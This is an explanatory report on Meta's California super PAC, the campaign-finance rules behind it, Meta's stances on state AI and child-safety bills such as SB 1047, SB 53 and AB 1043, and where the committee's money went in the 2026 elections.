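# Meta's California super PAC and state AI regulation

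## How Meta set up and controls the committee

Meta Platforms, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, created the political committee Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California, or Meta California, in 2025 to help elect candidates for state office who favor light regulation of artificial intelligence. Meta gave it $20 million ahead of the 2026 elections, in which Californians chose a new governor and most of their legislators. California is especially important to the AI industry because many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters there and because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so a California law can in practice become the national standard.

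### The rules on campaign money

Meta California is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It buys its own advertising and mailers for or against candidates rather than contributing to their campaigns. Each purchase is called an independent expenditure.

California caps direct contributions to candidates. *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*, published by the state's campaign-finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, lists the limits for 2025 and 2026. A person or company may give $5,900 per election to a candidate for the Assembly or Senate, and $39,200 to a candidate for governor. The primary and the general election count separately, so one company can give the same legislative candidate $11,800 across both. A committee that gives to state candidates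 may accept only $9,800 a year from any one source, but there is no limit on contributions to a committee that doesn't give to candidates, which is how a single company could lawfully deposit $20 million.

The US Supreme Court drew this line in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), when it held that government may limit gifts to candidates, since a large gift can buy a favor or appear to, but may not limit what people spend independently on political speech. In *Citizens United* (2010) it gave corporations the same freedom to spend. The theory is that a politician owes less for help that he neither requested nor directed. Critics of the rule have reasonably questioned ever since whether politicians feel that way about a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign.

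California's voluntary spending limits for Assembly candidates are $784,000 in the primary and $1,373,000 in the general election. Twenty million dollars is enough to cover nine candidates spending up to those limits in both elections. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that total spending on Assembly and Senate races was more than six times that amount, exceeding $128 million by October 29, 2026, up from $74.2 million in 2022.

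Even when the amounts are unlimited, committees must file itemized reports of what they receive and spend, which the California Secretary of State publishes. In the last 90 days before an election, a committee must report any independent expenditure of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. The regulator also publishes the ten largest donors to each large committee formed to support or oppose a single candidate or ballot measure. If a donor is itself a committee, the list includes that committee's main donors. The FPPC (2026) lists show Meta Platforms, Inc. directly under the entry for Meta California.

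The committee's California filings are the main record of its donors and spending, because federal disclosure adds little. Meta classes the committee as a Section 527 organization, a type of tax-exempt political group. Such groups normally report their donors and spending to the Internal Revenue Service, but the investigative newsroom ProPublica notes an exemption for groups that work only on state or local offices and already file public reports with a state.

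California's top-two primary also affects how a company can use this money. Since 2012, all the candidates for a seat have run in one primary, and the first two go on to November, whatever their party. In the 2026 race for governor, those two were the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton, but in a heavily Democratic district they may well both be Democrats. Voters then can't use party labels to choose between them, Republicans and independents help decide which Democrat wins, and outside money can tip a contest between a candidate who wants stricter technology laws and one who doesn't. Because Democrats hold a supermajority in the legislature, a company that backed only Republicans would change few votes on AI bills, so promising to support candidates of either party is close to a practical necessity.

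### The founding

Meta funded the super PAC before announcing it. *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, an analysis of state disclosures by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, dates the company's $20 million transfer to July 2025. A month later, Meta also made ordinary capped contributions of up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. Those contributions totaled at most $118,000, less than 1% of the super PAC transfer.

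POLITICO made the plan for the committee public on August 26, 2025, and Reuters followed. Meta spoke of spending "tens of millions" of dollars, a statement of intent that has since caused some confusion. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC*, which drew on POLITICO's report, noted that the company had disclosed no exact budget. Meta gave the committee $20 million in 2025, the smallest amount that fits its description. CalMatters counted a little over $25 million from Meta to 44 California committees that year, including $5 million to California Leads, a separate committee that Meta and Google fund for legislative races. That total leaves no room for a large second deposit. Meta California returned $3 million of the $20 million to the company in August 2026, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which relays reporting by The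 New York Times.

Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, justified the committee by saying that California's "regulatory environment could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger the state's lead in technology. He said the committee would back candidates of any party who wanted to keep that lead. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* adds that Meta said it would look for candidates who support AI progress and American technology leadership, and who want parents to decide how their children use technology. The last criterion has more to do with Meta's older business, social media, where the company has been fighting state laws on child safety for years, than with AI models. It made the committee's remit wider from the start than the headlines about AI suggested.

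POLITICO expected Rice and another Meta policy executive, Greg Maurer, to lead the committee. Both work in the department that handles Meta's dealings with government, so the people choosing which candidates to support would work alongside those who lobby them once elected. By contrast, outside political operatives run California Leads. In September 2025, Meta told the technology site The Verge that it would decide later who had the final say over candidates and whether to promote them on its own social networks.

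Meta now gives a fuller account on its political engagement page. Its Head of Global Policy oversees all corporate political activity, with help from the policy, communications and legal departments. A board committee made up entirely of independent directors oversees the company's policy on political contributions. The page lists four political organizations through which Meta supports state candidates, including Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several other states.

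### One company's money

Companies have put money into politics for a long time, usually by one of two routes, and Meta California follows neither.

The older route is the corporate PAC. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress or president, so a company sets up a committee to which its employees may give limited amounts of their own money. Meta has had one since 2011. The political-donations tracker run by Citation Needed, a newsletter about the technology industry, lists a $5,000 gift to it from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, in January 2026, and gifts of the same size from several other executives. ProPublica's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Pac* shows that the fund took in $19,646 in the reporting period that ended that month and had about $100,000 in the bank. Meta California started with two hundred times that balance and did not need employee contributions.

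The newer route is the industry coalition, a model that cryptocurrency companies built in 2024. One example is Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose launch became public in the same week as Meta's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, described it as a $100 million effort backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Members of a coalition have to agree on targets, so they spend on the interests they share.

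A company that founds and funds its own super PAC doesn't have to negotiate with other donors. Campaign-finance experts told The Verge that such PACs are exceedingly rare (Nguyen, 2025, *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*). But Airbnb set one up for New York City's 2025 mayoral race, and Uber has several, including one in California. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, pointed out that Meta could admit partners, but it would lose the control that comes with being the only donor.

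### Whose choices?

Rick Hasen, an election law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Nguyen that the super PAC is in effect a way for Zuckerberg "to spend the company's money on his political choices".

Meta's ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, but most of Zuckerberg's are Class B shares, which carry ten. He now holds about 60.6 percent of the votes with about 13.4 percent of the stock, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). That majority lets him elect every director, and the directors supervise the managers who spend the money. All the other shareholders voting together could not replace a board that approved of the super PAC. Hasen said no single person has that power at Google.

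Hasen also found it curious that Zuckerberg had not used his own fortune, as Elon Musk did when he spent more than $235 million on Republican candidates in 2024. When Meta spends $20 million instead, Zuckerberg bears about $2.7 million through his 13.4 percent stake, and other shareholders bear the remaining $17.3 million.

Zuckerberg's control is unlikely to fade. His share of the votes was 53.7 percent in 2013 and rose as Meta bought back Class A stock. In October 2026 the company announced a new Class C share with no votes, which it can use to raise capital and pay staff without diluting his voting power. Other shareholders have objected to the dual-class structure for years. A 2026 proposal on it failed with 26.5 percent of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as seems likely, about two thirds of the other votes were in favor.

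Zuckerberg has the power to choose the super PAC's candidates, but that doesn't prove he does so. Hasen said only that Meta would not be running a super PAC if Zuckerberg were against it, which means he has a veto, not that he picks the candidates. Meta states that its executives' personal political preferences do not influence its contributions. Outsiders can hardly check that, and the independent directors who oversee the policy owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes. The directors do have some independence, however. During the months of bargaining that led to the Class C shares, those negotiating with him discussed resigning if they could not reach a deal.

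Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth of California's billionaires on the November 2026 ballot, is a better test of Hasen's claim, because Zuckerberg's interest in it was plainer than Meta's. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a company filing that forecast a "multi-billion dollar tax payment" for him. If Meta California existed to serve Zuckerberg's personal interests, it would have had good reason to spend against the tax. Yet it does not appear in the FPPC donor lists for the three large committees opposing the tax, whose leading donors include the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The lists cover only large gifts and may miss money given through an intermediary, but the committee's absence is still evidence against the strong form of Hasen's claim.

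Another explanation for the committee is that AI regulation affects Meta's business, and companies spend money on laws that affect them. Google, which Hasen contrasted with Meta, also gave $5 million to California Leads. Zuckerberg's votes meant that no shareholder could have stopped the super PAC, but Meta's business interests are enough to explain why it wanted one.

### The theory about rivals

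In September 2025, Nguyen suggested that Meta might use the committee against its competitors. A coalition attacks politicians who threaten the whole industry, while a committee with one donor could also attack a politician who likes AI but favors rules that suit another AI company. Two of the people she interviewed offered explanations for why Meta was acting alone. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit critical of the large technology companies, guessed that Leading the Future had not invited Meta, which had been trying to hire away other labs' researchers with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, thought this was one of the likelier explanations, but added that Zuckerberg may just like to operate alone. Zuckerberg had led the founding of an immigration-reform group, FWD.us, more than ten years earlier,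 and Meta was the main funder of an advocacy group, the American Edge Project, during the antitrust fights of 2022.

All of this was conjecture by people outside the company, made before the committee had bought any advertisements. Neither Johnson and Kimelman nor the FPPC lists record a race in which Meta California opposed a candidate for siding with a competitor. Campaign filings rarely show motives, so the lack of a recorded case is not conclusive, but the visible alliances suggest otherwise. Meta shared California Leads with Google, its largest rival in the state. Meta California also gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a housing bond on the November 2026 ballot, and the next two donors listed were OpenAI and Anthropic, at $500,000 each.

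## What Meta wanted from California's lawmakers

When Brian Rice announced the committee in August 2025, he argued that California's rules could hold back AI. Meta also told Fox Business that what happens to the state's technology companies affects growth, jobs and competitiveness across the United States. By March 2026, the company was describing its purpose more broadly. It told CalMatters that the money would help elect candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry", a phrase that doesn't mention AI and could cover almost any law that affects Meta.

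Part of Meta's complaint was the number of bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted more than 50 AI bills in California in 2025. Because there is no comprehensive federal law, other states are writing rules too, and a company that offers a model nationwide must either follow the strictest rule everywhere or build different versions. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised a California law that the company had endorsed, he said federal standards were still essential "to avoid a patchwork." Meta also tied its case to a technological race with China.

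The number of bills exaggerates the burden, since many never pass and legislators weaken others before passing them. Meta's responses to particular bills are better evidence of what it wanted.

### SB 1047: testing and liability

Meta first publicly opposed a state AI bill in June 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The bill, Senate Bill 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million or took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or carry out a highly damaging cyberattack, and to submit the results to the state. The bill would also have made them liable for harm their models caused.

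Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter of objections. He argued that the bill would require companies to meet standards that did not yet exist, because industry and governments were still working out how to test a model for the dangers the bill covered. He described the science in 2024 fairly, but the same facts could equally support a law that started with simple tests and tightened them later.

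Sherman also said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta had more at stake here than its rivals because it gave away its language model, Llama, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it can't do either once people have their own copies. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing models if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them, and that startups that relied on free models would suffer.

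Wiener replied that the bill neither covered startups nor banned open source. That didn't address Meta's argument that liability would discourage companies from releasing models even if the law allowed it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth-led AI safety group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the real objection was to liability itself. Gandhi said technology companies were not used to the standards that apply to almost every other product. These accounts can both be true, since giving away Llama increased Meta's exposure to liability and Meta was therefore also protecting its own business when it defended open source.

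The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed it in August. While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, the AI Alliance, a coalition that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, repeated the argument that the bill would burden open-source development. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach.

### SB 53: disclosure

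Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which took its final shape after the experts reported in June. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. Wiener told Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, that SB 1047 was "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 "more of a transparency bill".

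The new bill required much less of Meta. The privacy group EPIC notes that the bill left out several of the earlier testing and safety requirements. Senator Scott Wiener's office described it as writing into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

Even so, Meta's lobbyists targeted SB 53 earlier in 2025, according to *Meta to spend tens of millions on pro-AI super PAC* (2025), an article on the technology site TechCrunch. The company had softened its position by September 23, when the bill had passed and was waiting for Newsom's signature. Spokesperson Jim Cullinan told Zeff that Meta supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation, and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction" but could be improved. Newsom signed it six days later. Meta then called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California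 AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Meta may have softened because legislators had revised the bill, or because it was about to become law and there was little to gain from attacking it. The public record doesn't show which. Opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections, and the final law contains a heavily edited version. But when the San Francisco Public Press sought records showing who had influenced the text for its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a Senate committee released none of the direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

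Meta ended up friendlier to SB 53, at least in public, than the industry's trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechNet, a national association of technology companies, all opposed the bill.

### Children, chatbots and age checks

Meta openly supported one 2025 bill before it passed, Assembly Bill (AB) 1043 by the Oakland Democrat Buffy Wicks. It requires makers of operating systems and app stores to tell apps how old a user is. A parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone, tablet or computer, and the device then passes one of four age brackets to apps such as Instagram. The state attorney general can seek up to $7,500 for each intentional violation.

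Dan Sachs, Meta's vice president of state policy, said in a statement released by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office that the bill would "centralize age verification within app stores and operating systems, which Meta supports". This benefits Meta because most of the work falls on Apple and Google, which make the main phone operating systems. But once Meta's apps receive the age signal, the company can no longer claim not to know that a user is a child. Google also backed the bill, while Apple stayed silent and the film studios' trade association opposed it. Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

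POLITICO's *California age verification bill backed by Google, Meta, OpenAI heads to Newsom* (2025) reports that the companies backing the bill hoped other states would copy it. So Meta can't object in principle to state technology laws, or to California setting a national standard, if it likes the standard. The article also says Google, Meta and their allies preferred the bill to laws in Utah and Texas partly because it lets children download apps without a parent's consent. That preference is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to back candidates who want parents to decide how their children use technology.

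Two other bills that year dealt with companion chatbots, which are built to hold personal, continuing conversations. SB 243, by the Democratic senator Steve Padilla, requires chatbot companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and to repeat the reminder every three hours if the user is a minor. Companies must also have a procedure for preventing content about self-harm and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Newsom signed SB 243.

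AB 1064 was much stricter. Its author, the Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted to bar companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit exchanges. An earlier version also covered chatbots that might attempt therapy or cause a harmful emotional attachment. The Senate narrowed the bill, but trade groups still asked for a veto in a letter organized by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025). The groups acknowledged the improvements but objected to "vague and ambiguous definitions".

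The trade group TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on advertisements against AB 1064, and TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether, which was much the same argument the trade groups had made. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign by "the Big Tech lobby".

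Meta's own position on the two chatbot bills is much less clear than its position on SB 1047 or AB 1043. The company offers chatbots in its own apps, so the outcome may have been a win for it, but a trade group's letter isn't proof of what any one company wanted, as SB 53 had shown two weeks earlier.

The veto only delayed stricter rules. In September 2026 Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills, including SB 1119, which limits how long minors may spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119.

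Another of the 13, AB 1709, probably matters more to Meta because it affects core features of Instagram and Facebook. Under the law, a social media company must either turn off "addictive" features for anyone younger than 16, including autoplay and feeds that never end, or bar that age group altogether. The best-documented objection came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a ban on social media for under-16s.

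### Data centers

Meta also played a background role in the 2026 fight over data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Of the four data center bills legislators tried to pass in 2025, only one became law, and by then it only required a study of the centers' electricity demand. Newsom vetoed another that would have required companies to disclose their water use.

In 2026 legislators considered seven data center bills. Some would have moved the cost of new power lines and equipment from households to data center operators, and others would have required operators to disclose or estimate their water use. Padilla's SB 887 would have required an environmental review for every project, with faster approval for projects that met conservation standards.

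San Jose Inside's *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash* (2026), an article by CalMatters reporters, examined lobbying filings for the first half of the year, which did not show Meta, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI lobbying legislators directly on data center bills. Trade groups lobbied instead. One, the Data Center Coalition, spent roughly $60,000 opposing nearly every bill and complained that the water rules singled out data centers among industrial users. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at The Utility Reform Network, which represents electricity customers, called such groups "a mouthpiece for the tech industry".

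That arrangement lets a company benefit from opposition without putting its name to it, so outsiders can't tell how strongly Meta objected, or to which bills. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), legislators and Newsom's office reached a compromise in late August on two bills about electricity demand and avoided a statewide moratorium on construction. Both bills passed on August 31. Newsom signed new data center laws in his final weeks of bill signing, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026).

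### Lobbying and behested payments

Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, its most in any year since it began lobbying there in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million that year, Anthropic a little over $200,000 and OpenAI about $155,000. Meta's lobbying money, which pays people to make its case to officials already in office, is separate from the $20 million it gave its super PAC. California requires companies to report their total lobbying spending each quarter but not the amount spent on each bill, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the $4.6 million went toward lobbying on AI.

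Meta also made 34 behested payments, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties. Behested payments are gifts that a company makes to charities, nonprofits or public bodies at an official's request. The official must disclose the gift and receives no money, but can take credit for it with the local cause that benefits. The law sets no limit on the size of these gifts.

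Izzy Gardon, a spokesperson for Newsom, told CalMatters that the payments were public and "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". Newsom's record gives some support to that claim. He vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064, but he signed SB 53 over the trade groups' objections and later approved the strict social media law. These decisions show that he does not always do what the industry wants, but they do not rule out the possibility that the payments brought easier access to his office.

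### The argument over regulation

Wiener has challenged the claim that regulation will drive the industry away. In 2024 he recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus from California before it passed a privacy law in 2018. "We passed it. That did not happen," he said. The industry replied that AI is different because foreign competitors are so close behind. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill and Chinese open models took the lead anyway, though that doesn't prove SB 1047 would have been harmless.

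Meta's worry about a patchwork of state laws is more persuasive, because following different rules in different states is costly even if each rule is sensible. OpenAI went further and asked Newsom to let AI companies comply with federal standards alone. Wiener answers that Congress is unlikely to pass meaningful safety rules, so waiting for it would leave the companies to regulate themselves. His argument is stronger as long as Congress doesn't act.

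After Newsom signed SB 53, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said California had shown it could lead on AI safety "without stifling progress". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group responded that new laws must not place undue burdens on innovative companies. The two sides disagree mainly about which burdens are undue. Their statements are too general to settle much of that dispute, and the law had not yet taken effect when they made them.

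Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that technology companies need so much money because they are unpopular and "on the wrong side of history". The companies say they support candidates and policies that match their priorities, and Johnson and Kimelman report that the industry sees itself as advocating for its interests like any other group. Bracy has a point about public opinion, at least on data centers. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their communities. But unpopularity doesn't show that Meta was wrong about any particular bill.

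### Strict rules or all rules?

Meta opposed strict AI rules, if "strict" means rules that hold it responsible for what people do with its models, but it did not oppose all regulation. It campaigned for AB 1043 and praised SB 53 after it became law. In his reply to Meta's 2024 letter, Wiener warned that some in the industry were "opposed to any and all forms of AI regulation", which is too strong as a description of Meta.

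Still, Meta has given up little by supporting regulation. AB 1043 puts most of the work on other companies, and Meta praised SB 53 only after the Legislature had passed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, although the law applied to Anthropic too. Where Meta's position is clear, it did not support any bill before passage that would have placed a heavy new duty on Meta.

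## Where the money went in the 2026 elections

About $4.8 million of the $20 million that Meta gave to Meta California is easy to trace, and most of that went back to Meta.

| Item | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Received from Meta | $20 million | 2025 |
| Support for Xavier Becerra for governor | about $1.2 million | May 2026 |
| Campaign for Proposition 1, the housing bond | $602,000 | before the November 2026 election |
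| Refund to Meta | $3 million | August 2026 |
| Unaccounted for | about $15.2 million | |

The last figure was calculated by subtraction, so it may include advertising for legislative candidates, transfers to other committees, consultants' fees and cash that the committee still holds. The committee has to itemize its spending in its state filings, but press accounts of individual races often name Meta without saying which committee paid. For example, a "Meta-funded political action committee" helped Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember who won an Assembly seat, according to *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026). That committee could be Meta California or California Leads. Becerra is the clearest case of a candidate whom Meta California supported.

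### The governor's race

Meta waited until two weeks before the June 2 primary to help Becerra, a former state attorney general and member of President Biden's Cabinet. According to *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs*, a press release from the rival campaign Steyer for Governor, Meta gave $950,000 the evening before it told 8,000 employees on May 20 that it was cutting their jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* reports that Meta gave another $245,000 to a pro-Becerra committee in late May.

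The two gifts total $1.195 million. The New York Times reported that Meta California spent about $1.2 million on Becerra, so this is almost certainly the same money. If so, Meta California paid others who were already campaigning for him instead of buying these advertisements itself.

By mid-May, Becerra was a fairly safe choice. A state Democratic Party poll put the Republican Steve Hilton at 22 percent, Becerra at 21 and Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat running to Becerra's left, at 15. Many technology investors had preferred Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose. More than two dozen billionaires helped direct about $15 million to Mahan's campaign and its allies, but he finished sixth. FPPC's *June 2026 Primary Election* lists the seven largest donors to one pro-Mahan committee, who gave $3.17 million of its $3.27 million, and Meta is not among them.

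The American Prospect (2026), a liberal magazine, saw three motives for the $950,000: to have a governor who owed Meta something, to signal to other technology donors that they should give up on Mahan, and to help keep Steyer out of the November election. Steyer was the only candidate who supported the billionaire tax, which would have cost Zuckerberg personally a great deal. Of everything in the committee's record, this gift best fits Hasen's suspicion that Zuckerberg spends Meta's money on his own politics. But Meta had enough reason of its own to prefer Becerra, because Steyer also promised to tax AI and to create a state agency to protect workers from its effects. Steyer's campaign said he was the only candidate with a plan to tax AI.

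The $1.2 million probably did not decide the race. In *Special Interests Spend Record $51 Million to Boost Xavier Becerra*, Steyer for Governor counted $51 million in special-interest spending for Becerra or against Steyer. Meta California's share of that would be a little over 2 percent. Steyer had spent roughly $200 million on his own advertising, about four times the special-interest total. According to the same release, some of the $51 million came through the Chamber of Commerce, whose funders included Meta. Meta may therefore have put more than $1.2 million into the race, although this information comes from an opponent with an interest in making the sum look large.

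Becerra appears to have beaten Hilton in November. Asian Journal News' *Mark Pulido wins Assembly seat spanning Los Angeles and Orange counties* (2026), published four days after the election, links to an article about Becerra making history in California.

### The refunds

On October 16, 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into super PACs for the midterms. The American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), Meta's committee for races in other states, returned $22 million in two payments in July and August. Meta California returned $3 million in August. According to Anastasakos, a company spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and declined to say more.

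Anastasakos calls the $65 million a pledge, but the committees must have received any money they refunded. After the refunds, Meta had $40 million in the two committees, including $17 million in California.

The refunds began the month after California's primary. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* reports that most of the candidates Silicon Valley preferred had fallen short, and presents this as a sign of growing hostility to the industry. The timing suggests that Meta may have concluded its spending was achieving less than it had hoped, but it may also simply have budgeted too much. Meta cut much less in California than elsewhere. ATEP gave back 49 percent of its money, and Meta California gave back 15 percent.

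### California Leads

Meta also helped fund a second committee, California Leads, which concentrated on legislative races. It started with more than $10 million. Meta and Google gave $5 million each, and the rest came from SV Angel, the venture capital firm of Ron Conway, a Democratic donor and ally of Governor Newsom. The political operatives who run the committee include Nathan Click, a longtime Newsom adviser.

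The committee says that its donors neither pick candidates nor shape strategy, according to *'Woke up the sleeping giant'* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this, and it may not matter much, because Click and his colleagues know what Meta and Google want from Sacramento and will need more money for the next election. Donors who can decline to give again have influence even if they never discuss a candidate. Still, Meta has less control over this committee than over Meta California, since it has to share the committee with Google and accept the operatives' choices.

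Meta gave the first $5 million directly, not through Meta California. CalMatters counted about $25 million in gifts from Meta to California committees in 2025, and nearly all of that was this $5 million plus the $20 million for Meta California. If the $5 million had come out of Meta California's funds, Meta's gifts would have totaled only a little over $20 million.

The source of any later money from Meta is less clear. California Leads had spent $17 million by November 2026, and *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) describes its funding as mostly from Meta and Google. Some of the $15.2 million missing from Meta California's account could have ended up with California Leads. The $17 million that California Leads spent is separate from the $17 million that Meta California had left after its refund, and adding the two could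 count some of Meta's money twice.

California Leads often had the same aims as Grow California, a new committee that spent $24 million. Both backed moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones. Grow California's main funders are Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire, and Tim Draper, a venture capitalist. Meta is not among them, so the $24 million should not be counted as Meta's spending. Larsen said he had started Grow California before anyone proposed the billionaire tax, but that the tax "woke up the sleeping giant" by bringing other wealthy people into state politics.

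### Assembly District 67

The race for Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties, shows how this money could affect an election. In April 2026 Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, looked likely to reach the November ballot. She had endorsements from the California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Internal polling put her well ahead of the next Democrat, Cerritos city councilmember Mark Pulido.

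Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, nearly 12 times the state's voluntary spending limit for an Assembly candidate in a primary. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000. Two local cardrooms, which are licensed gambling businesses, spent $500,000 supporting Briceño.

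Pulido and Paulo Morales, a Republican, took the two places on the November ballot. Briceño was out of the race five months before the general election, in which far more people vote. Pulido then beat Morales, with 68,236 votes in the unofficial count of November 5.

The top-two primary made the timing of the money important. If Briceño and Pulido had both advanced, she would have had until November to raise money and answer the attacks. Because a Republican took one place, the two Democrats were in effect competing for the other in June. A traditional Democratic primary would also have eliminated one of them, but only Democrats, or Democrats and independents, would have voted in it, and the party's endorsement might have counted for more. Under the top-two system, Pulido could seek votes from voters of any party or none.

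Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido had survived the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". She is not a neutral source, and campaigns tend to publicize internal polls that flatter them. But the order of events supports her claim. She was the established candidate and led before the advertising began, and her opponents' side then outspent her supporters many times over. Spending $9.2 million in eight weeks very likely made some difference in a low-turnout Assembly primary.

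It is unclear how much of the $9.2 million came from Meta, and whether Meta paid through California Leads, Meta California or both.

### Assembly District 12

Heavy spending did not always succeed. In District 12, north of San Francisco, Jackie Elward, a progressive Rohnert Park City Council member with union support, won her seat even though a super PAC spent nearly $4 million on a Democratic opponent, a Marin County supervisor. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) says the super PAC's money came from two Silicon Valley billionaires. That description fits Grow California but neither of the committees Meta funded, so the result was not a defeat for Meta.

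Elward made the spending an issue, telling voters that billionaires should have no say in the race, and the outside money came to define the contest. Briceño also had union support and the state party's endorsement, so labor backing alone can't explain why one won and the other lost. The obvious difference is that Briceño faced more than twice as much money. But the districts and opponents also differed, and two races are too few to show how much money it takes to beat a progressive.

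### How much did the money decide?

By October 29, outside groups had spent $128 million on Assembly and Senate races, already well above the 2024 total of nearly $100 million. Johnson and Kimelman found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to those groups. These interests also fully or partly funded five of the ten committees that spent the most.

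Grow California and California Leads together spent $41 million, which Wolffe puts at 30 percent of all independent expenditures on legislative races. That implies a final total of roughly $137 million. Other groups therefore spent about $96 million, close to the 2024 total. The technology industry's new committees account for most of the recent growth, though other donors might have spent more or less without them.

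At least nine business-backed Democrats, including Pulido, won seats after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million. Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember, won Senate District 10. According to Holtzclaw (2026), in *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off*, technology PACs and investors spent $3.41 million on him in the primary, which eliminated the consumer advocate Anne Kepner and San Jose councilmember David Cohen. The $3.41 million figure comes from The Truth About Tech Money, a website critical of the industry's spending.

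Almost all of the candidates the new committees favored won in November, but many were Democrats in safe Democratic districts, which makes the success rate less impressive, as the political analysts KQED cites also noted. Pulido, for example, was likely to win with or without more help once he was the only Democrat left against a Republican. The November rate also excludes any favored candidates who lost in June.

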